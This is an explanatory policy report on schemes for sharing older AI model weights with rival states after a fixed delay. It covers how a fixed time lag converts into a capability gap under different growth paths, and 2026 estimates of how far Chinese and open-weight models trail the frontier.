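# Sharing Older AI Models After a Delay: Fixed Time Lag or Fixed Capability Gap?

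## What does it mean to share older AI models after a fixed delay?

Sharing older AI models after a fixed delay is a proposal for keeping rival powers in balance as AI improves. The leading state would give each of its models to a trailing rival a set time after completing it. With a delay of one year, the rival would always have at least what the leader had a year earlier. The leader would keep a lead, and the rival would know how long that lead could get. In return, the rival would accept some restraint, such as giving up a dangerous line of research. No two states have tried this. The proposal is part of a wider set of ideas about sharing the benefits of AI, and its closest historical parallel is the bargain over civilian nuclear technology.

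The main difficulty with a fixed delay is that it sets the lead in months, while a rival fears a lead in ability. The same delay gives a larger lead in ability when progress is faster.

### Weights, the frontier and the fear of a growing lead

For practical purposes, an AI model is its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run, study and modify the model without repeating the training. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell answers over the internet. This matters for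 any sharing deal because a supplier can cut off an online customer at any moment but cannot recall a copied file.

The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given date. The "public frontier" includes only released models, and a developer may have something stronger in-house. Few countries can reach the frontier. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that a state outside the leading group has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts the leader's systems, the leader can copy its data, worsen its terms of trade or withdraw the service. If it doesn't, it may fall behind in industry, science and military power.

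American allies saw their dependence on US AI in June 2026. On the 12th, the AI company Anthropic blocked foreign nationals from its two most capable models under a directive from the US Commerce Department. It couldn't single out foreigners on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The directive was probably the first export control on particular AI models rather than on the chips that run them.

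A rival has more to worry about than an ally does. At the extreme, it may fear that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper on technology races, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that AI might come closer to this than older arms races did, because further advances in AI remain useful for much longer. By comparison, if two navies have a hundred ships each, one more ship changes little, and once two nuclear powers can destroy each other, neither has a material need to be able to do it twice.

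The lead could also widen if AI research is automated, meaning that AI systems do most of the work of designing and training their successors, because whoever has the best models would also have the best tools for making better ones. If progress speeds up sharply as a result, researchers call that period "takeoff". It is uncertain whether this would happen. Stafford and Trager cite I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that a self-improving machine might quickly reach abilities that are hard even to comprehend, but they add that steeply diminishing returns could prevent it.

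### From training run to handover

The agreed delay is the time that a sharing agreement sets between the leader finishing a model and the recipient getting it. Suppose the delay is twelve months and the leader finishes training a model in January 2027. For the next year, only the leader has the model. It can sell access, use the model in its laboratories and ministries, and use it to help build the next one. The recipient gets the model in January 2028. By then the leader has a newer model, finished in, say, June 2027, which the recipient will get in June 2028. The recipient therefore gets a series of models, each a year old when it arrives.

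A real agreement would have to specify several things that this outline skips, including which event starts the delay. A company can use a model internally for months before customers see it. If the delay starts at public release instead of the end of training, models will be older when they are shared, and the leader will have a reason to release late.

A sharing scheme must also specify what the recipient gets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sketches a US-led partnership among allies, describes two options. Users in member countries could access the model online, or a licensed body in each country could receive the model itself and run it for local users. Either might work between allies. But a rival couldn't rely on online access, because the leader could switch it off in the kind of crisis the rival is worried about. The basic form of the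 scheme is therefore a transfer of the model's weights.

Once the leader shares a model's weights, though, it cannot take them back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of ways to release AI models, counts this as a separate drawback and assumes that a sophisticated user can remove any safeguards that come with the weights. The leader would therefore have to accept its rival running the model without restrictions once the delay ends.

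A recipient who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot, is free to download but far too large to run on a laptop. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that it needs advanced chips in data centres, almost all of them from American firms. Commey's model therefore uses one date for the release of the weights and a later one for their effective use. If a recipient needs four months to get a model running at scale, a twelve-month delay becomes sixteen months in practice.

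### Time lag and capability gap

The time lag between a leader and a follower in AI is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two sides' best models today. On a chart of capability against calendar time, with a rising curve for each side's best model, the time lag is the horizontal distance from today's point on the follower's curve back to the leader's curve. The capability gap is the vertical distance from that same point up to the leader's curve.

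If the follower depends entirely on handovers, its capability curve is a copy of the leader's, shifted right by the agreed delay. The agreement keeps the horizontal distance between the curves, the time lag, constant. The vertical distance, the capability gap, depends on how steeply the leader's curve is climbing, which a fixed delay does not control.

Under a fixed delay, the capability gap can widen if progress speeds up. Suppose two states agree on a one-year delay when the frontier is rising by 10 points a year on a test that both accept. The recipient's newest model is 10 points behind the leader's, which both governments find tolerable. Then the leader's models take over most of its AI research, and the frontier begins to rise by 10 points a month. A year later, the recipient is 120 points behind. Both states have kept to the agreement, and every model has arrived on time, but the agreement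 has failed to preserve the balance it was meant to protect.

The same clause can also hurt the leader. If progress stalls for a year, the year-old model it must share is about as good as its best one, and it loses its lead.

The states could instead have fixed the capability gap. If they had agreed to hold it at 10 points, the delay would have been a year at the old pace of progress and a month at the new one. This approach protects the recipient from being left behind, but the leader has to share very recent models just when they are most valuable and least understood. The two sides also have to agree on how to measure capability, which a fixed delay doesn't require.

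Whether a given delay helps followers also depends on their unaided lag, which is the time lag they would have with no agreement at all. Followers train their own models, hire researchers, copy published methods and sometimes steal, so a handover only helps if the delay is shorter than the unaided lag. CFR estimates that China is around six to eight months behind the United States. On that estimate, a one-year delay would give China nothing today that it could not already match. The agreement would work more like insurance, helping China only if its unaided lag grew past a year.

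### Where the idea comes from

The earliest clear statement of the scheme seems to be a passing remark by Stafford and Trager. Their paper is about a bargain in which the laggard in a technology race gives up one dangerous kind of research and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. They model it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons renounced them and got help with civilian nuclear energy.

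They argue that paying the laggard instead of sharing knowledge would not sustain the deal. A laggard that has received a lump sum can keep the money and go on racing. With regular instalments, the leader no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead, and a laggard that sees this coming will refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, and that continuing threat gives the leader a reason to honour the deal.

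Their mathematics assumes that both sides know what a "unit" of research is. In practice somebody has to define one, and they suggest that the leader could either hand over "all research product up to a certain date" or disclose particular technical milestones on a schedule. They treat this choice as secondary to incentives, but it seems considerably more important if the pace of progress can change tenfold, because a laggard that falls too far behind loses the threat that the bargain depends on.

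The nuclear parallel is also loose. The treaty's sponsors could share power stations and forbid bombs because the two are different things. An older AI model differs from a new one only in being weaker, and a fixed delay doesn't determine how much weaker.

Later papers took a broader view of sharing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries without their own. Most of the case for it concerns development and access, but the paper also makes a more speculative strategic argument that such a body might soften the consequences of falling behind in an AI race. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gave the field its usual definition of benefit sharing: efforts to speed up international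 access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI, whether by sharing the resources for building it, access to finished systems, or the money it earns. The paper identifies growth in poorer countries, technological independence, and the geopolitical interests of the leading states as the three motives in calls for benefit sharing.

A fixed-delay scheme gives others access to AI models after a set time, for a geopolitical reason. It aims to make "losing" the AI race seem less harmful, and so weaken the urge to run it recklessly, though a narrower gap can also tempt those who are behind to compete. Sharing could even extend to competitors if the United States became extremely dominant and wanted to reassure other powers that their basic economic and security interests were safe. That would probably face greater political and security obstacles than sharing with anyone else.

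Multinational development is another response to the same fear. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together instead of waiting for other countries' older ones. They doubt that the present flow of free models will last, because they expect the leading states to press developers to stop publishing open-weight models as these approach the level that worries security agencies. If they are right, the case for a binding schedule over voluntary releases is stronger, but their prediction also suggests that a leading state would be reluctant to sign one.

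Developers were using time as a tool of release policy before these proposals. Commey's standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, smaller versions first. Commey also analyses a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get a model early and the public gets it on a set date. This gives the head start to people who will use it to protect others, whereas a fixed-delay agreement between states leaves it with the developer.

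No government appears to have proposed a fixed-delay scheme as of early December 2026. The closest official ideas would decide access by how trusted the recipient is or how dangerous the model is, rather than by the model's age. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreign users, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). That would help allies, but they are not the states that a balancing scheme has to reassure. In the same week, China offered free AI to developing countries and called for a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026).

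Chinese policy on open-weight models seems to be moving towards a sort of schedule based on capability. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging approach under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in the country. It is unclear what American rules allow. The Trump administration has not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments at all.

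## How does a delay in months become a gap in capability?

Under a fixed delay, the recipient trails by whatever the leader has added since it finished the model it is now handing over. To find the capability gap, add up the leader's progress over the length of the delay. Write L for the agreed delay, C(t) for the leader's capability at date t on some agreed scale, and r(t) for the speed of progress, meaning the rate at which C is rising at that date. If the recipient relies wholly on handovers, the gap g is

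g(t) = C(t) − C(t − L) = ∫ r(s) ds, with s running from t − L to t.

On a chart of the pace of research against time, the capability gap is the area under the curve for the last L months. The agreement sets L, the width of that area, and the pace of research sets its height.

In the earlier example of a twelve-month delay, the frontier's pace jumped from 10 points a year to 10 points a month. In the first fast month, the leader gains 10 points while the recipient, still getting models from the slow period, gains less than one, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 19. It reaches 65 after six months and settles at 120 after a full year, when the delay covers only fast months. The gap changes at the rate r(t) − r(t − L), the leader's current speed minus its speed one delay earlier. Because the gap grows gradually, the recipient has some months to notice the problem. If the leader slowed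 down again, the gap would also take a year to shrink back.

### Three growth paths over twelve months

If frontier capability grows at a constant rate r, a delay of L produces a constant gap of r × L. A clause that sets the delay in months then has the same effect as one that sets the gap in points.

Many measures of AI grow by multiplication, though. One of them is the time horizon. The AI-testing organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If a quantity like this doubles every D months, the leader's value is 2^(L/D) times the recipient's. With a delay of twelve months:

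- a doubling time of seven months puts the leader about 3.3 times ahead;
- a doubling time of four months puts it 8 times ahead;
- a doubling time of one month puts it 4,096 times ahead.

The first two are close to measured trends, while the third is hypothetical. METR (2026) fitted a doubling time of 196 days to models released since 2019, 131 days to those since 2023 and 89 days to those since 2024. Over a 365-day delay, these give ratios of about 3.6, 7 and 17. Two negotiators could therefore both use METR's data, start the trend line in different years, and get ratios for a one-year delay that differ almost fivefold. The ratio also depends on which tasks are used to test the models. For models since 2023, METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131, which would make the one-year ratio 4.6 instead of 7.

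The capability ratio grows exponentially with the speed of progress, so a small error in the speed becomes a large error in the gap. Doubling the speed squares the ratio. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. As an illustration, if something that used to double every four months sped up by the same factor, its one-year ratio would rise from 8 to 64, with a range of 15 to 512.

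The third path is runaway growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the level already reached. Its simplest form is C = A/(T − t), where A is a constant and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. Starting a year before T, the next doubling takes six months, the one after it three months, and so on. Under a delay of L, the leader's capability divided by the recipient's is

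C(t)/C(t − L) = 1 + L/(T − t).

With a twelve-month delay, the ratio is only 1.1 ten years before T, but it rises to 2 a year before, 3 six months before and 13 one month before. Even a year before T, the recipient is closer to the leader than it would be under ordinary exponential growth with a seven-month doubling time. A recipient that judged the delay by the current gap would therefore realize late how large the gap would become.

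There are good reasons to be careful with this curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) found that a runaway curve fits 12,000 years of world economic output remarkably well and reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman also recalls that the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and, evidently in jest, predicted infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth had peaked in 1968. T, the date when the curve reaches infinity, is best read as the date by which the formula must have broken down. For AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a runaway curve. That comparison cannot rule out a change since then, but the older record does not justify assuming a runaway path.

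The formula also applies when nothing is handed over. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same curve for national economies. If two isolated countries grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. If both instead follow the same runaway curve from different starting sizes, the ratio between them grows without limit. The smaller country stays a fixed number of years behind the larger one on that curve, but its share of their combined size becomes negligible.

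### From a tolerable gap back to a delay

Negotiators might prefer to choose an acceptable gap first and then calculate the delay that produces it. On an exponential path with doubling time D, keeping the leader at K times the recipient's level requires a delay of D × log₂K. An eightfold gap is three doublings, so it requires a delay of three doubling times. On the runaway path, the required delay is (K − 1) × (T − t), or seven times the time remaining for an eightfold gap.

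| Path of the frontier | Leader's multiple under a 12-month delay | Delay that holds an eightfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 | 21 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | 8 | 12 months |
| Doubles every month | 4,096 | 3 months |
| Runaway, one year before T | 2 | 84 months |
| Runaway, one month before T | 13 | 7 months |

Economists worked out this conversion for exponential growth long before anyone applied it to AI. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) proposed comparing groups by "time distance", the number of years between the dates at which they reach the same level. In one example, men's wages in 1976 were 37% higher than women's, and men had reached the women's 1976 real wage in 1969, so the time distance was seven years. Sicherl showed that under steady exponential growth, the time distance equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of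 the two levels, divided by the growth rate. The wage figures imply growth of about 4.5% a year. At 9%, the same 37% difference would have been a lag of three and a half years.

Sicherl pointed out that when both sides grow faster, the lag between them shortens even if the ratio stays the same. A sharing agreement fixes the lag instead, so faster growth raises the ratio.

Sicherl also distinguished the time since the leader was at the follower's level from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. For a recipient that relies entirely on shared models, both equal L, because it will receive today's best model in L months. For a follower that does its own research, the two can differ greatly. An estimate that a country is "eight months behind" usually refers to the first, and it predicts the second only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did over the same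 range.

A related confusion is that "year" can mean either a calendar year or a fixed amount of progress. The World Bank's *Measuring development in years* uses the second meaning when it puts Finland at least 150 years ahead of the five least developed countries, counting in years of typical development since 1950. A country can make one such year of progress in more or less than a calendar year. In an AI agreement, "one year behind" fixes a time lag, while "behind by one year's progress at the 2025 pace" fixes a capability gap.

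If the speed of progress is changing, the delay that holds a given gap is changing too. Setting the gap's rate of change to zero gives

L′ = 1 − r(t)/r(t − L),

where L′ is the change in the delay per unit of time. The fraction compares the leader's speed today with its speed when it built the model now due for handover. If they are equal, L′ is zero and the delay can stay as it is. If the leader now works three times as fast, L′ is −2. The delay must shrink by two months every month, and the recipient must get three months' worth of the leader's past output in that month. Whenever progress is accelerating, in other words, the recipient has to receive models faster than the leader originally made them.

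In the 10-point example, the frontier's speed rises twelvefold, so L′ is −11 and the delay drops from twelve months to one within a month. In that month, the leader hands over nearly all of its last year of work. On the runaway path, where r now stands for the percentage growth rate, an eightfold gap requires the delay to fall by seven months every month until the formula breaks down.

The time a recipient needs to put a model into use limits how small the gap can be. If that takes four months and capability doubles monthly, the leader will be sixteen times ahead of the model the recipient is running, even if it shares every model the day it is finished. No delay clause could then keep the gap to eightfold. The recipient would need more chips and engineers to deploy models faster, or the leader would have to slow down.

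### Why the scale matters

Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every four months and the delay is twelve months. When the leader can manage eight-hour tasks, the recipient can manage one-hour tasks, a difference of seven hours. A year later the figures are 64 and 8 hours, and a year after that 512 and 64. The leader's horizon is always eight times as long, but the difference grows from 7 hours to 56 and then 448. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, the gap stays at three steps.

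So two governments looking at the same models could disagree about whether the agreement was holding. Which of them would be right depends on the military or economic value of an extra doubling, which can't be determined by mathematics alone. If each doubling brings a similar advantage, the ratio is the measure to watch. If advantage comes from long projects that the leader can finish and the recipient can't start, the widening difference in hours is a warning sign.

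Equal proportional gains in time horizon needn't be equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A clause that allowed the leader a tenfold advantage would have permitted a small difference in ability at short horizons and a large one at longer horizons.

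One practical advantage of ratios is that an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out, whereas it would multiply a difference in hours by that factor. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which might make the doubling time wrong as well.

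The scale is becoming less reliable for frontier models. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, so those tasks could not reliably distinguish the 64- and 512-hour models in the example above. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

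The time lag doesn't depend on the units used to measure capability. The date when the leader first matched the recipient's present level stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order.

### Releases come in steps

The formulas so far treat capability as a smooth curve, but in practice it rises in steps, each time a developer finishes a better model. Suppose the leader completes a new model every eight months and shares each one twelve months after completing it. Its lead then alternates between one generation and two, with four months at each. The lead grows when the leader finishes a model and shrinks when it shares one. The average lead is one and a half generations, which is the twelve-month delay divided by the eight-month interval, but the lead at any given time is half a generation above or below that average.

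Real releases are less regular. *WeirdML Time Horizons* lists the successive record-holders on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with horizons based on a language model's estimates of human working time. Treat the public frontier as a single leader and imagine a recipient getting each record model twelve months after release. At the end of September 2025 the recipient has o1-preview, with a horizon of 6.2 hours, and the leader has GPT-5, with 14.5. The ratio is 2.3. Three more records follow for the leader:

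| Date | Leader's best model | Horizon | Ratio to the recipient's 6.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 2.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 22.3 hours | 3.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 30.6 hours | 4.9 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | 6.1 |

The recipient receives no new model during this time, because no model set a new record between September 2024 and April 2025. Its next delivery is o4-mini, in April 2026, with a horizon of 8.4 hours. The smooth formula, using the fitted doubling time of 4.8 months, gives a constant ratio of about 5.7. The actual ratio nearly triples in five months, even though both sides keep to the schedule. Some of this increase is probably noise, since the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone runs from about 22 to 62 hours.

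A single release can bring a large jump in capability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised METR's estimate from about 5 hours to about 12. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted a rise to about 6.4 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the range of uncertainty was 5.3 to 66 hours.

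Progress in steps also complicates the time lag. The leader stays at the same level for months between releases, and Sicherl (1999) points out that time distance can have several values when a level occurs at more than one date. An agreement would need a rule for when the lag starts, presumably the first day the leader reached the level. It would also have to specify whether a promised maximum gap applies every day or on average, because the leader could breach a daily limit by finishing an unusually good model shortly before a handover was due.

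### Leads in ideas and leads in clock time

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has described making the easy mistake of treating a lead in months as a lead in capability. In an August 2019 blog post, he argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft" takeoff, one resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had thought such an advantage required a sudden jump by a single AI project.

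A 30-year technological lead over everyone else was plausibly enough to dominate the world during and after the Industrial Revolution, though probably not for much of earlier history. Kokotajlo inferred that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, so in a takeoff 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in today's technology industries. An AI project that began the takeoff with one and kept it for a few years could become able to take over.

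Kokotajlo thought there was a reasonable chance that a company that kept its inventions to itself would keep its lead. Such a company loses income by refusing to sell them, and spies and defectors carry ideas away. But it alone can use the inventions it withholds, and a known leader attracts talent and investment and can lobby for rules that hamper its competitors. He argued that no country achieved such dominance in the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to steal from an entire economy. During an AI takeoff, they would have a few years at most to steal from one corporation.

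In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.) The historical conjecture still seemed right to him, but his claim about keeping the lead had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A project can be 90 ideas ahead or three years ahead, where three years is the time its rival will need to have as many ideas as the project has now. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project must hoard ten times as many ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

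The review explains this with a toy model. Several projects discover ideas, each at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. A project can publish a discovery so that everyone can use it, or hoard it so that rivals must find it themselves.

Suppose first that every project shares nothing. The leader has more ideas, so it discovers new ones faster and its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

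Now suppose that the leader makes only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from published work. As publication speeds up, both the leader and its rival advance faster, so the lead in time shrinks sharply even though the lead in ideas still grows slightly. As an invented example, say the leader is 90 ideas ahead and its rival gains 30 a year, mostly from published work, which makes the lead three years. If ideas are published ten times faster and the rival gains 300 a year, a 90-idea lead amounts to less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 900 ideas that its rival lacks. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

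A recipient that relies on handovers under an agreed twelve-month delay always stays twelve months behind. Kokotajlo's conjecture implies that this lag could become decisive as progress speeds up. If a 30-year lead was decisive at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a one-year lead would be decisive at thirty times that pace. The conjecture is a loose analogy, though. When a commenter suggested that dominance should depend on the lead in ideas instead of clock time, Kokotajlo agreed that it might and called his own model "a bit janky".

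A real recipient would also do its own research, so the source of the acceleration matters. If most new ideas spread, the recipient's lag without the shared models shrinks as progress speeds up, and models shared after a year are obsolete when they arrive. If the leader develops most new ideas in-house and keeps them secret, that lag holds steady or grows. The shared models are then useful, but a twelve-month delay leaves the recipient far behind. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage.

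Forethought expects a good deal of capability to spread by default, because companies want to sell their products abroad and rivals learn from what they can buy or read about. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Stopping this spread would take a large, coordinated government effort. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review objected that leaking and spying depend partly on people, and may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking of the lead.

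## How far behind are trailing models today, in months and in capability?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the public frontier. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The first American model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and scores 158.6, so K3's time lag was a little over four months. Its capability gap was about five points, since the leading American model in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5.

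The lag in months can grow while the capability gap stays the same. In Epoch's data of 1 September, no Chinese model had beaten K3 and no American model had beaten Fable 5. The gap was still five points, but the lag had grown to almost six months, only because more time had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro was released.

### What an ECI point means

The ECI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. It can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

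The ECI scale has no natural zero, so percentages of a score mean very little. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. K3 is 3% behind Fable 5 if you divide one score by the other, but 16% behind if you count both scores up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.

The scores are also uncertain (K3's 90% range runs from 154.7 to 159.7), and they shift when Epoch AI adds results and recalculates the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 data and 147.1 in the September 2026 data, although both scores are for the same release. That difference of about three points is more than two months of progress at the recent pace.

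### What a one-year delay was worth before and after September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting models since then and found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A 12-month delay therefore used to leave a gap of 6 points and now leaves a gap of 14. Keeping the gap at 6 points would have meant cutting the delay to about five months.

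Those two numbers don't show how uneven the transition was, because reasoning models also gave the frontier a one-time boost of nearly five points. Suppose a recipient had always been getting the best public model from exactly one year earlier. On Epoch's trend lines, its gap would have jumped from 6 points to 11 in September 2024, climbed to nearly 19 over the following year, and then dropped to 14 when the recipient got the first reasoning models.

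The gap varies even more with real releases. Under a twelve-month delay, the recipient would have received GPT-4, which scores 126.2, in mid-March 2024, when the best model was Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5. The recipient would still have had GPT-4 when OpenAI released o1, at 142.7, on 17 December, and would have been 16 points behind. GPT-4's error range is about nine points wide, so the March gap isn't reliable, but the December gap is far too large to be noise. On 1 September 2026, the recipient would have had GPT-5 and been 12.5 points behind.

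### Open-weight models: four months or six?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (rounded to three in its headline). The average capability gap was 7 points. The 90% ranges were wide, at 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

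Epoch AI repeated the study in May 2026 for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (range 7 to 11). Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may have grown slightly since the earlier study, but four months is well within that study's range.

These figures don't seem to fit the trend, because eight points in four months is 24 points a year, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch decides that an open-weight model has caught up.

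For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. A model that is probably weaker can therefore count as having caught up, which shortens the lag. The capability gap doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it is the difference between the two best estimates. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Over six months, a gap of 8 points implies a pace of 16 points a year, and a gap of 7 points, the low end of the range, implies 14.

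For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.0. The first leading model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), released on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind. But the two models' error ranges overlap. If the looser rule counts them as level, the lag runs from 11 December, when the next leading model came out, and is just over four months.

If two states were considering an agreed five-month delay, the choice between these two rules would determine whether the recipient saw any benefit in the arrangement.

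### China and the United States

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models using data up to December 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

Chinese models were seven months behind and open-weight models only three or four, even though almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that Meta's Llama models count as open but not as Chinese. Another is that the China study treated two models as equal only if they were within one ECI point, which is usually stricter than testing whether the difference is statistically significant.

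The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's own text, reproduced in Hacker News' *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, lists nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on.

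The eight-month lag is twice Epoch's four months for the same spring, but the private questions need not be the reason, because the ECI gives a similar lag for this model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, a level the American frontier passed with GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scores less than two points more, yet it was only five months behind. The American frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025, so a model scoring just below GPT-5 can be over three months further behind than one scoring just above it.

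Kimi K3 caused a sharper disagreement in July. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. Only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so K3 was about five weeks behind on that index. On the ECI, as above, it was over four months behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Mowshowitz added that the lag was fewer months than before, but that more now happens in each month.

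Some newer estimates are in percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October the figure was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-run newspaper. These figures suggest that the gap narrowed, but converting them into months requires knowing the scale and how fast the leader was improving on it. The most recent forecast is that the gap could widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

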